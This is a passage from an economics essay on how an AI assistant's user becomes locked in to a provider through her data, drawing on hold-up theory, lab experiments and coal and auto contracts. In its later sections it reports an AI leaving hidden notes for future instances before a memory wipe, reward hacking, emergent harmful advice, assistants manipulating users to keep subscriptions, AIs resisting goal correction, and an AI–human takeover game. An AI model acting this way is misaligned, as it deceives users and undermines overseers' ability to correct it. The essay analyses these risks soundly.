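where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value, before any coordination, that a manager could achieve alone. If she could achieve a fifth of it alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people in the manager's position may lose bargaining power and have less reason to invest in their skills.

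The model applies to a bookkeeper whose employer pays for the assistant. She tells it how each client likes things done, and her explanations stay in the employer's workspace. A successor can start from them, so she can no longer count on her knowledge to make her hard to replace.

Ruth works alone and pays for her own subscription, so the model fits her less well. Much of her file concerns her own preferences, which the provider cannot earn much from without her. Her client records put her at more risk, because a competitor who had them could offer to do her clients' books.

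The model also gives every asset a single owner. That suits a store, but data can be copied, so Ruth and the provider could each have a complete copy of her file. And the model has only one headquarters, whereas Ruth's fallback is a rival provider that could do more for her with the file than she could alone.

Finally, the case for central ownership depends on gains from coordination, but Ruth's notes on late payers are of little use to other customers. Providers do gain from learning across many users' data, but they can do that and still let Ruth have a copy of her own. Users therefore lose protection just as firms do, but most of the case for central control doesn't apply to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that rules on data portability could help decentralised competitors.

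### Payment in advance

Providers compete for Ruth before she has told them anything. In the example with s = 0, each new customer is later worth $25 to a provider, so it should be willing to spend up to $25 to attract her, perhaps through a low introductory price. Competition could therefore give Ruth in advance everything the provider will later take from her, as in the simplest models Klemperer describes.

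But she gets that $25 for signing up, however little she then teaches the assistant. An hour of teaching still brings her only $5, so she still stops after five hours, and the $12.50 of surplus is still lost. Providers also can't tell which new customers will confide the most in their assistants, so they will pay everyone according to the average. A user like Ruth, with an unusually rich history, will then give up more later than she received in advance.

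### The provider's investment

The provider also invests in Ruth's file by summarising her conversations and drawing conclusions from them. It gains less from that work if she can take the results to a competitor. According to Grossman and Hart, giving one side more control strengthens its incentive to invest but weakens the other side's, and the side in control may invest too much.

Suppose the provider's effort also adds $10 of value per unit, at the same rising cost. If nothing is portable, each side keeps half of what it adds and does five units of effort, and the total surplus is $75. If everything is portable, including the provider's work, Ruth does ten units and the provider does none, and the surplus falls to $50. If only Ruth's contribution is portable, she does ten units, the provider still does five, and the surplus rises to $87.50.

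The objection therefore applies to a rule that gives away the provider's own work, but not to one that covers what Ruth told the assistant. Her information and the provider's work are sometimes hard to separate, since a summary mixes her facts with the provider's conclusions. The objection is also weaker the less the provider spends on her in particular. Most of its money probably goes into models that serve all its customers, and it keeps those if she leaves.

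Grossman and Hart apply their theory to a similar asset, the client list of an insurance agent. An agent who serves clients well earns commissions later, when they renew. If the insurer owns the list and then raises its prices or neglects its service, the clients leave and the agent loses those commissions. An agent who owns the list can move the clients to another insurer. But the agent could also move them just to earn more, so the insurer has less reason to spend money finding clients.

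The agent should therefore own the list where renewals depend on the agent's effort, and the insurer should own it where clients would stay anyway. American figures from around 1980 fit this. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short, and about 12% in life insurance, where people rarely switch. Another explanation was that insurers keep control of clients to protect their spending on advertising, but Grossman and Hart argue that this does not account for the gap between the two kinds of insurance. Ruth can cancel every month, and much of the assistant's usefulness to her comes from her own effort. On this reasoning, she should control the file or at least have a usable copy.

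### What a contract can protect

The parties could also try to prevent hold-up by agreeing on terms in advance. According to the theory summarised by Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, a suitable contract can protect an investment that benefits the investor, even when the parties are free to renegotiate. But if the investment benefits the other side, a contract open to renegotiation may be no better than none.

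Ruth's case is easier because her teaching mostly benefits her. If the price were fixed for two years, she would keep the full $10 from each hour and teach for all ten hours. But the provider could still lower the message limit.

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. A seller could spend €8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to the buyer from €10 to €22. With no contract, the buyer then offered a price, which the seller could only accept or refuse. Purely selfish buyers would offer almost nothing, so sellers who expected that would never adapt the product. Yet the seller adapted it in 41.5% of pairs.

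Other pairs could sign a contract first. A fixed price of €15 made things worse, because the seller received it whether or not the product was adapted. An option contract gave the buyer the right to buy at €15, a price worth paying only for an adapted product. When the pair had no other way to trade, the seller adapted the product in 90.9% of pairs. In another version, the buyer could ignore the option and offer a new price. In theory that makes the option worthless, but the seller still adapted the product in 67.2% of pairs.

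Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a contract, even when it does not bind anyone, acts as a reference point for what people think they are entitled to. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, also found that an initial contract strongly affects what people later agree to. A provider's published price may likewise discourage it from raising the price if customers would resent an increase, but we can't tell from experiments between two people how much a company with millions of subscribers would care about that resentment.

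Communication also helps. In the experiment in Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?*, one party invested and then both bargained over the result. Investment was low when the two could not communicate. A message from one side improved coordination, and pairs that reached agreement mostly divided the gains fairly. In the working-paper version, Ellingsen and Johannesson also object to the assumption in most models that the two sides ignore what the investor spent when they bargain. They argue that if the two sides have similar power, several outcomes are possible, and some repay the investor well enough to support the best level of investment.

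The equal split in Ruth's example makes the assumption they criticise, because it divides the value without counting her hours. If the provider allowed for those hours before splitting the value, she would teach more. But their argument requires both sides to have similar power, and Ruth has little. A provider could at least make promises. *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, by Ellingsen and Johannesson, found that promises reduce hold-up and are more credible than threats. In the paper's model, a fair-minded person is more likely to keep a promise to be fair but less likely to carry out a threat to punish.

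Laboratory evidence only partly supports the property-rights model. *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, 2008) confirmed that ownership affects investment and that people settle on the most efficient arrangement. But that arrangement was joint ownership, which the theory did not predict. Neither a model in which everyone is purely self-interested nor one in which everyone cares about fairness explains the result. Control over Ruth's file may therefore matter in much the way the theory predicts, but it does not follow that one side should have all the control.

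### When AI agents do the bargaining

Ruth may soon have an AI agent that chooses her subscriptions and deals with the provider's agent. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested whether contracts that work between people also work between AI agents. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the same game in 96 business settings, with amounts in thousands of dollars. The table compares how often the seller adapted the product.

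| Contract | Prediction for selfish players | People (Hoppe and Schmitz) | AI agents (Yao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | Never | 23.4% | 0%, as buyers refused to sign |
| Option without renegotiation | Always | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option with renegotiation | Never | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents matched the selfish prediction exactly. The sellers never adapted the product without a binding contract, so the researchers asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted one. None offered more than $1,000, though the product was worth $22,000 to each of them. In a separate test, all 768 sellers that received a low offer accepted it. One wrote that in a single deal "rejecting buys no future leverage".

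The sellers made the same choices without the instruction to maximise profit, so that instruction was not the cause. Describing the deal in ordinary language, with no payoff formulas, did not help either. Opus buyers that continued their own earlier conversation were sometimes more generous, and with no contract they offered at least the cost of the work in 11 of 64 cases. Across all the versions in which the buyer was free to name the price, two of 5,194 sellers adapted the product. One of the two, a DeepSeek model, expected to receive the full value of $22,000, but the buyer offered $1,000 and the seller lost $7,000.

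These were single deals between agents that could not message each other, so reputation and promises could not influence them. The human figures come from a separate study with real money at stake. Each agent was acting for a buyer or a seller in a business deal, and agents with broader instructions might behave differently. Still, people in the laboratory invested partly because they expected some fairness from the other side, and between these agents that expectation would have been wrong. If Ruth's agent dealt with a provider's agent of this kind, she would need terms the provider could not reopen, or a file she could take elsewhere.

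The results also depended heavily on who set the price. When the seller made the final offer and there was no contract, every seller adapted the product, asked for $21,000 or $22,000, and got it. When the seller made the final offer but the buyer had the option, no seller adapted the product. The buyer could have taken an adapted product for $15,000, which would have left the seller only $7,000 after costs, whereas an unadapted one sold for $9,000 or $10,000.

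## When mutual dependence protects the user

The common-stake view argues that the investments that make hold-up possible can also make it too costly. The AI agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment met only once, so a buyer that underpaid had no later business to lose. Ruth's provider does have later business to lose, because it hopes to bill her again next month.

### Specific assets as hostages

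Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure treaties. A king whose daughter lived at a rival's court had a strong reason to keep the peace. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that businesses use specialised, irreversible investments in a similar way. Such an investment can be a threat, as when a firm builds a plant to scare off rivals. It can also be a commitment, because a partner has reason to trust a firm that would lose its investment if the relationship ended.

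Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, works this out for a buyer who orders a product and may later cancel. Suppose the seller spends $10 on equipment that is useful only for this order, and another $20 to make the product if the buyer still wants it. The buyer doesn't know what the product will be worth when ordering it, and any value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. If cancelling is free, the seller has to charge about $35.50 to break even, because it recovers the $10 only when the order goes ahead. The buyer then cancels whenever the product is worth less than $35.50, even if it is worth more than the $20 it would cost to make.

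Now suppose the buyer leaves a $10 deposit, which the seller keeps if the buyer cancels. The price falls to $30, and the buyer goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than $20. The buyer's average gain rises from $20.80 to $22, while the seller breaks even in both cases, so the benefit goes to the buyer, who gave the hostage.

A seller holding cash as a hostage might provoke a cancellation to keep it. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally to send the ugly one, because the other court will be less tempted to keep her. By this standard, much of Ruth's file is a fairly safe hostage. Her preferred tone and layout are worth a good deal to her and almost nothing to anyone else. Her clients' records and the details of her divorce are riskier, since other people might pay for them.

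But a hostage restrains only the party that would lose it. Williamson cites an arrangement in which franchisees rent their land from the franchiser on short leases. A franchisee caught cutting quality has to move out and loses what it spent on the site, so the investment restrains the franchisee but not the franchiser. Ruth's year of teaching likewise assures the provider that she will stay. Williamson argues that suppliers will charge less to buyers who have tied themselves in this way, so she might get a better price. But to be protected from the provider, she needs it to have something to lose too, which is mainly her future payments.

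### Agreements that depend on future business

A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because each gains more from continuing the relationship than from breaking the agreement once. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that people enforce such agreements without courts, through social sanctions or by cutting off valuable relationships. In the strictest version, which Williamson takes from the economist Lester Telser, the injured party can only leave. Ruth is close to that position, since suing over a message limit would hardly be worth it.

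Suppose the provider could make a one-off gain G by exploiting Ruth, and that she would then leave. The provider would lose its monthly margin m, which is what she pays minus what it costs to serve her. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next month. It is lower if the provider is impatient or if the relationship may end anyway. The lost margins are worth

dm + d²m + d³m + … = d/(1 − d) × m

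so exploiting her does not pay as long as

G ≤ d/(1 − d) × m

Leaving would cost Ruth $50 in the earlier example, so let G be $50. If d is 0.95, then d/(1 − d) is 19. A monthly margin of $5 makes her future business worth $95, which is enough to protect her, but a margin of $2 makes it worth only $38. The lowest margin that protects her is about $2.63.

The result depends heavily on d:

| Monthly discount factor | Value of future business at a $2 margin | Value of future business at a $5 margin |
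|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $18 | $45 |
| 0.95 | $38 | $95 |
| 0.99 | $198 | $495 |

When d is 0.95, a dollar due in a year is worth only 54 cents today. Few companies discount future money that heavily because of the delay alone, so most of the discount would have to come from the chance that Ruth will stop needing the service or leave for some other reason. A provider that is running out of cash might have an even lower d, and at 0.90 even a $5 margin no longer protects her.

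A known end date is worse, because in the last month the provider has no future business to lose and will exploit Ruth. If both sides expect that, the provider gains nothing by behaving well the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Telser's agreements therefore work only if the end date is uncertain. A hostage works even when the end date is known, because whoever gave it loses it as soon as they breach the deal, and Williamson applies his model to deals with a fixed end. Ruth has no hostage from her provider, so she has the least protection when it already plans to close the service.

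The gain from a breach can also rise suddenly. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, accepts that most people do what they say most of the time, but expects one side to abandon the spirit of an agreement when an unusual disturbance raises the stakes enough. In a shortage of computing capacity, for example, cutting Ruth's message limit might be worth far more to the provider than usual. A year of fair treatment in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how the provider would treat her during a shortage.

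### How lock-in weakens the threat to leave

So far, the example has assumed that Ruth will leave once the provider exploits her. But suppose the provider announces extra charges that will total $45 and then stop. Leaving would save her $45 and cost her $50, so if she believes the announcement, she stays, and the provider loses nothing. Her threat to leave is believable only if she expects further charges or is angry enough to leave at a loss. Some people are, but Ellingsen and Johannesson found that threats to punish were less credible than promises.

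If she might stay after a breach, the provider has less to lose from one. With a margin of $5 and a d of 0.95, its expected loss is $95 multiplied by the probability that she leaves. She is safe from a breach that would gain the provider $50 only if that probability is at least 53%.

As her file grows, the provider can take more from her before leaving becomes worthwhile. Once leaving would cost her more than $95, a $5 margin doesn't protect her even if she is certain to leave, and she is also less likely to leave. The main tension in the common-stake view is that the same data increases the provider's temptation to exploit her and weakens the penalty for doing so.

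The margin may also grow, because she might buy a more expensive plan if the assistant becomes more useful. At a d of 0.95, each extra dollar of switching cost would have to add at least 5.3 cents to the monthly margin to keep her safe. On a flat subscription, the margin may well shrink instead, since a user who relies on the assistant more will send more messages, which cost the provider money to answer.

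According to Williamson, firms deal with growing dependence by signing longer contracts backed by credible commitments, or by merging. Ruth can't merge with her provider, so she has to rely on commitments.

### What each side would lose

We can test whether the dependence is mutual by comparing what each side would lose and could not replace. Ruth would lose $50. With a $5 margin, the provider would lose $95 of future business, which looks like more than enough to deter it from mistreating her.

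But the provider loses the full $95 only if nobody takes Ruth's place. If it is short of computing capacity and other people want to sign up, it can give her share to one of them. In the earlier example, a provider could afford to spend up to $25 on winning a new customer. If replacing Ruth costs $25, the provider loses only about that much when she leaves, so it profits from a breach worth $50. A provider with plenty of spare capacity could have served both customers, so it would risk losing the full $95.

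The provider has also invested little in Ruth that it can't use elsewhere. Its models and data centres serve everyone, and a searchable index of her chats is cheap to build. If she leaves, she can take a copy of her transcripts to another provider, but the first provider keeps its own copy unless she gets it deleted. A princess, by contrast, could live at only one court, and her father got her back when the treaty ended.

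The prospect of many users leaving can restore some of the balance between users and the provider. If the provider took $50 from each of a million users like Ruth, it would gain $50 million but lose $95 for each user who left. About 526,000 departures would wipe out the gain. Even 300,000 might be enough if the news also deterred 226,000 people from signing up who would each have been worth $95 to the provider.

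For that to work, users have to notice the breach and hear about it from one another. They will easily notice a lower message limit but may miss a slightly weaker model at busy times. The provider must also be unable to single out the users least likely to leave. Somebody has to monitor the provider too, which is rarely worth one customer's time. Williamson notes a similar problem with utilities, whose customers pay for a connection in advance. There, a specialised third party such as a regulatory commission can limit what the company takes from them later. A legal duty of loyalty to users would have much the same purpose.

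The common-stake view therefore holds up well when the provider has a healthy margin, many observant users and one policy for all of them. It is weakest for a user who has a large file and a cheap plan, and whom the provider can easily replace.

### Whether the data can bind an AI system

The provider fears losing money. For Ruth's data to bind the AI system itself, the system would need something to lose too, and three things would have to be true:

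- The system has aims of its own, so that the end of the relationship can set it back.
- It is worth less outside the relationship.
- Nobody can copy it or give it other work, because otherwise it could pursue its aims just as well without her.

The evidence on whether AI systems have lasting aims is mixed. Hadfield and Koh, writing in September 2025, cite experiments in which language models made choices as consistent as those of a textbook economic agent, but they also cite work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences. In one safety test, Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself before an expected memory wipe. That looks like a lasting aim, but Hadfield and Koh note that people may try to reprogram an AI system's preferences. A provider that can change those preferences can also remove the system's reason to be loyal to Ruth.

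Ruth's assistant does not meet the other two conditions. It is a general model that receives her file as text, and it works equally well for the next customer without that file. Many copies run at once, so the others are unaffected when her subscription ends. A small add-on trained only on her would lose its value when she left, but the loss would fall on whoever owns the add-on.

The condition for relational contracts gives the same answer, since an assistant with no subscription income has a monthly margin of zero.

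### Peace through trade between humans and AI systems

An AI system would have a margin to lose if it could earn and keep an income. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose this as a way to prevent a catastrophic conflict. They consider AI systems that match humans at most work, make long-term plans and have goals that humans don't share. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI system attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are illustrative:

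| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| Humans leave it alone | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each in peace. A peace treaty would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

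Courts can enforce small deals, however, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their example, every deal is worth 3 to each side, while an attack still brings the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more from trading than it would have from attacking.

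That number leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would in general only increase the number of deals needed, but if the discount factor per deal is 0.9994 or lower, no number of deals is enough. At 0.999, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 today. The factor could easily be high enough if the two sides make many deals a day and both expect the trade to last. An AI system that thought humans might soon revoke its rights would discount future deals heavily.

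The historical evidence mostly supports the idea that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence is about humans, who could not copy themselves or expect to win a war without losses.

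One objection Salib and Goldstein consider is that humans may run out of things to sell. They reply that a worker can be worth hiring even if the employer is better at the job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost billings, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI system might likewise hire people to save its scarcest resource.

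The system would not be short of time, since it can copy itself. If it were short of computer chips, it could still gain by paying humans to do work that would otherwise use those chips. If it were short of energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. An AI system that could win a war against humans while losing almost nothing would also have little reason to trade with them.

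Even when trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack and get 1,000 than to be defenceless and get nothing. So each side has to believe the other wants peace, and Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights early would help signal this. Another objection is that the rights might only postpone the conflict while the AI system grows richer and more dangerous. In response, they propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on the AI system improving its own abilities without human oversight.

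Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in an interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that property rights would survive the end of human work. He says the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska because everyone else would fear being next. An AI system that expected newer ones to make it obsolete would have the same reason not to rob humans. Filan objects that AI systems could distinguish those who still produce something from those who don't, and deny property rights only to the second group. Assadi replies that an AI system with savings would not want that rule, because one day it would be in the second group itself. His reply depends on AI systems expecting to become obsolete. Assadi considers whether continual upgrades would keep them useful, and asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan answers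 that developers can plausibly upgrade AI systems in ways that would not work on humans.

Assadi would give property rights only to AI systems whose desires persist from one setting to another, and he doesn't think Claude Opus 4.5 qualifies. Neither his argument nor Salib and Goldstein's has much to do with data about one user. Ruth's file makes her more valuable to an assistant that has it, but an AI system that wanted computing time could earn it from millions of other people. Trade might give such systems a reason to stay at peace with humans in general without giving them a reason to be loyal to Ruth.

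### Why dependence does not supply the right goals

An AI system that did depend on Ruth would have an incentive to continue the relationship, but not necessarily to do what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this gap by comparing an AI system's goals to an incomplete contract, as Hadfield and Koh also do. A developer trains a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. The rule always leaves things out, partly because some of what people value is too hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race, but the system learned to score more by circling the targets and never finishing.

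People also work under incomplete contracts, but laws and customs help fill the gaps. Suppose someone is paid for each box they carry across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI systems will need some way to consult such laws and customs.

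Current language models were trained on a lot of text about vases and would probably avoid this one, but their training can still produce goals that nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that researchers trained to put security flaws into code. It also began suggesting that users with marriage problems hire an assassin.

Making the system depend on the relationship could even widen the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research about jobs where only some of the work can be measured. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid per repair may tell customers they need repairs they don't. If a provider rewarded an assistant for renewed subscriptions, the assistant could score well by doing good work for Ruth, but also by keeping her records in a form no rival could use or by making her doubt she could manage without it.

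In such jobs it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, for example by paying teachers a fixed salary. A provider could likewise give renewals little or no weight. When the agent's decisions affect profits more than the employer's do, the best solution may be to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI: rewarding a system for broader results as well as for its immediate task. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also be scored on the network's growth and on bad publicity. That would align the system more closely with the company's interests, which are not always Ruth's. If she left without complaining, the harm to her would barely show up in those results.

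An AI system with a strong interest in its present goals might also resist changes to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with renegotiating a contract, where one side has to pay the other to accept new terms. If its developer discovered a mistake, a powerful AI system might likewise have to be "bought out" before it accepted a change, so it could demand concessions. The more it stood to lose from the change, the more it might demand.

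They see more promise in a system that is uncertain about its goal and treats what people do and say as evidence about it. Such a system has a reason to accept correction, because a correction is further evidence of what it should aim for. Ruth's file would be useful to it as a record of what she wants. But this holds only if the developer has made her wishes the goal, and the assistant would have as much reason to listen to her on her first day as after a year.

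## Evidence from firms: long contracts and vertical integration

Since the early 1980s, economists have tested Williamson's claim that firms respond to growing dependence by signing longer contracts or merging. Their results show how seriously firms take the risk of hold-up.

### What the theory predicts

Vertical integration means that one firm owns successive stages of production, as when a car maker makes its own engines. A publisher that bought the printing press would no longer have an outside owner to underpay. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews the evidence on two theories of when firms integrate vertically.

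The transaction-cost theory of Williamson and of Klein and colleagues predicts that a firm will make an input itself when production needs specific and durable assets, when the deal is complex, when quality is hard to verify, or when the future is uncertain. The property-rights model, by contrast, predicts that the supplier will stay independent if its own effort matters most.

### Which inputs firms make themselves

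*Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (Monteverde and Teece, 1982) is an early test covering 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. The study used a probit model to estimate how each feature of a component changes the probability that the car maker produces it in-house. The car makers were significantly more likely to make a part themselves if its design took more engineering effort, or if only one of them used it. The study included engineering effort because engineers working on a difficult part build up know-how that is hard to pass to another supplier. This know-how resembles Ruth's file more than a machine does, because it builds up through working together.

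Lafontaine and Slade collected later tests from industries as different as shipbuilding and shoes. The table counts the results by type of specific asset. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| What makes the asset specific | Typical measure | Results | Significantly more integration | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | How specialised the input is | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Human skill | Training or know-how needed | 7 | 6 | 1 |
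| Capacity built for one buyer | That buyer's share of purchases | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | Importance of being close together | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | Disruption if delivery is late | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The remaining six results were not statistically significant. Lafontaine and Slade call the overall evidence for the transaction-cost theory "overwhelming", but they also suspect that journals may prefer studies that confirm a theory. Many of the measures come from surveys of managers, and a manager whose firm already makes a part may be inclined to rate it as specialised. Few studies test whether specific assets matter more when contracts are incomplete, although in the theory hold-up requires both. The table counts only the direction of each effect, so it doesn't show how much money hold-up would have cost.

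Few studies have tested the property-rights model directly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found more vertical integration in British manufacturing where the buyer's industry did a lot of research, but less where the supplier's did. Similarly, franchise chains tend to leave outlets to independent franchisees when the franchisee's effort matters, and to run more outlets themselves when the value of the brand matters more. These results fit the pattern Grossman and Hart found in insurance agents' client lists and, like that pattern, support giving Ruth control of her file.

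### How long coal contracts last

Some American utilities build power stations beside a coal mine. This saves on transport, but it leaves the station with one obvious supplier and the mine with one obvious customer. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between mines and utilities and found that they signed longer contracts when investments specific to the relationship mattered more. Contracts were longer for power stations beside mines and in regions with little spot trading, which in this industry means deals of less than a year.

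A long contract is useful only if both sides keep to it after conditions change. When coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, utilities with older contracts had a reason to get out of them. Joskow (1989) studied this period in *The performance of long term contracts*. According to Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, he concluded that mines and utilities preferred honouring their contracts to renegotiating, breaking them or going to court. The contracts therefore protected the mines at the utilities' expense.

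Later reforms gave both sides more alternatives. A 1980 law freed railways to set their own prices and choose their routes, so utilities could buy from mines farther away. In 1990, Congress introduced tradable permits for sulphur emissions, and many power stations began blending different coals or switching between them, which made them less dependent on any one mine. Kozhevnikova and Lange studied 1,914 contracts and found that market-based regulation and the growth of spot markets shortened them, while larger quantities and having the power station beside the mine lengthened them. The average contract length fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to eight in the 1990s, according to Kosnik and Lange (2009).

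One weakness of these comparisons is that firms choose their investments and contracts together. A utility may build beside the mine because it expects a long contract. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to get around this by treating the 1990 law as an outside shock and using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in behaviour in a group the law affects with the change in a group it affects less. Where the law made investments less specific, utilities moved to shorter contracts at fixed prices. This is probably the best evidence here that dependence itself causes firms to seek protection, and that they seek less of it once they can deal with others. If rival assistants could use Ruth's file, she would be like a utility whose boiler can burn any coal.

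Trust also seems to replace some of the protection of a long contract. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, studied 89 contracts and found that partners who had previously dealt with each other signed shorter ones. That supports the common-stake view, although partners with a good record may simply have known better what to expect. Mines with more capacity dedicated to one customer had shorter contracts, which goes against the transaction-cost theory.

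### Whether ownership prevents exploitation

Most of these studies show firms protecting themselves against hold-up but do not measure it. If the protection works, there will be little hold-up to observe. Two studies in Lafontaine and Slade's survey come closer to measuring hold-up itself.

Erin Anderson asked sales managers about their sales forces, including whether salespeople distorted information to protect their own interests. Managers reported less of this from employees than from outside agents, and more of it when the relationship involved specific assets or when conditions were uncertain. The answers are opinions, and managers may think better of their own staff.

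*Efficiency and Vertical Integration* (Kerkvliet, 1991) uses cost data from power stations beside coal mines. Every station had some power to push down the price of coal, because its mine had few other convenient buyers. According to Lafontaine and Slade, the stations that shared an owner with their mine used this power significantly less and ran more efficiently. So the independent stations seem to have taken advantage of the mines' dependence to some extent.

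Forcing integrated firms to split up can make customers worse off. Several American states banned oil companies from running their own petrol stations, and three studies found higher prices, higher costs or shorter opening hours afterwards. Beer prices rose in British pubs when the authorities made brewers sell them, probably because brewer and pub then each added a profit margin. This evidence would count against a rule that forced Ruth's provider to sell off its memory business. It is much less relevant to a rule that let her take a copy of her file, because that would not break up the provider.

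### General Motors and Fisher Body

General Motors' (GM's) purchase of Fisher Body is the most famous example of integration as a cure for hold-up, and the most disputed. Fisher Body, run by several brothers, made car bodies for GM. In 1919 GM bought 60% of the company and agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. *Contracting on Time* lists other terms. The brothers got a share of the profits and half the voting rights for five years. The four younger brothers had guaranteed jobs for five years, and the two elder had seven-year contracts that they could leave after five. GM bought the rest of the company in 1926.

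Klein and colleagues described the case as a hold-up in their 1978 paper. The contract set the price at Fisher's costs, including labour but not interest on capital, plus 17.6%. Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected. In their account, Fisher could profit by using a lot of labour and little machinery, and it refused to put its plants next to GM's. GM found this intolerable and bought Fisher.

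Three articles in 2000 rejected this account. Ronald Coase, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, argued that the hold-up never happened and that Fisher had built plants close to GM's. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber, in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies had a relationship based on trust. They argued that GM wanted the merger to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and make fuller use of the Fisher brothers as executives. Robert Freeland, in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, agreed that GM wanted to keep the brothers, but argued that the merger increased their leverage over GM because GM now depended on their skills inside the company.

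Klein replied the same year with a narrower claim in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*. He argued that the contract had worked well at first because both companies gained more from continuing it than from exploiting it. In terms of the earlier formula, the jump in demand then made the one-off gain from exploiting the contract larger than the value of the relationship, and Fisher resisted investing in a plant that GM wanted in Flint.

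One merger isn't enough evidence to settle whether hold-up is common, and these economists disagree even about where the plants were. Lafontaine and Slade leave the case out of their tables because the articles on it are mostly qualitative. Freeland's point that GM couldn't buy the brothers' willingness to work along with the factories matters most for Ruth. Similarly, a provider that controls everything she has told it still can't make her tell it more.

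### Owning a supplier without buying from it

Firms also own their suppliers for reasons unrelated to hold-up. Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, examined American firms that owned plants at successive stages of production. About half of the earlier-stage plants reported shipping nothing to their own firm's later-stage plants, which suggests that the firms did not own those plants to secure supplies.

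Atalay and colleagues suggest that the purpose of ownership is often to share intangible inputs such as management know-how. After a takeover, the acquired plant came to resemble the rest of the buyer's business in several ways. A firm might still own a supplier as insurance and rarely buy from it, so the lack of shipments within firms doesn't rule out fear of hold-up. But it does make a merger between a firm and a possible supplier weak evidence that the firm feared hold-up.

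### What a household can do instead

The closest Ruth could come to integration is running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, on her own computer. Nobody could then cut her message limit or withdraw the model. But she would have to pay for the hardware, keep it working, and put up with any gap in quality. In the earlier example, her old provider could charge her at most $4.17 a month extra before she would leave. If running her own model would leave her more than $4.17 a month worse off than the subscription at its ordinary price, she would do better to stay and pay the extra.

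Ruth also has little reason to own the model, because the specific asset is her file. Car makers often own the specialised tools for a part while the supplier owns the factory. Ruth could likewise keep the file and rent the model.

A long contract would help Ruth less than it helps a utility. Coal is easy to measure once mined, so coal contracts list permitted levels of heat content, sulphur, ash and moisture. Most of the contracts in Kozhevnikova and Lange's data also let the price change with outside figures such as labour costs. Ruth's contract could fix the price and the number of messages, but the provider could still answer them with a cheaper model, and she would struggle to prove it. If the market price of AI fell, she would be overpaying, as the utilities were in the 1980s.

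Her third defence is a second supplier. A spare subscription at $20 a month would cost almost five times the $4.17 she is trying to avoid, so a second supplier makes sense only if she also uses it for other work or can get a free version. She would also have to teach both assistants, because one she hasn't taught is no better as an outside option than any assistant she has never used.

### Businesses that depend on a general assistant

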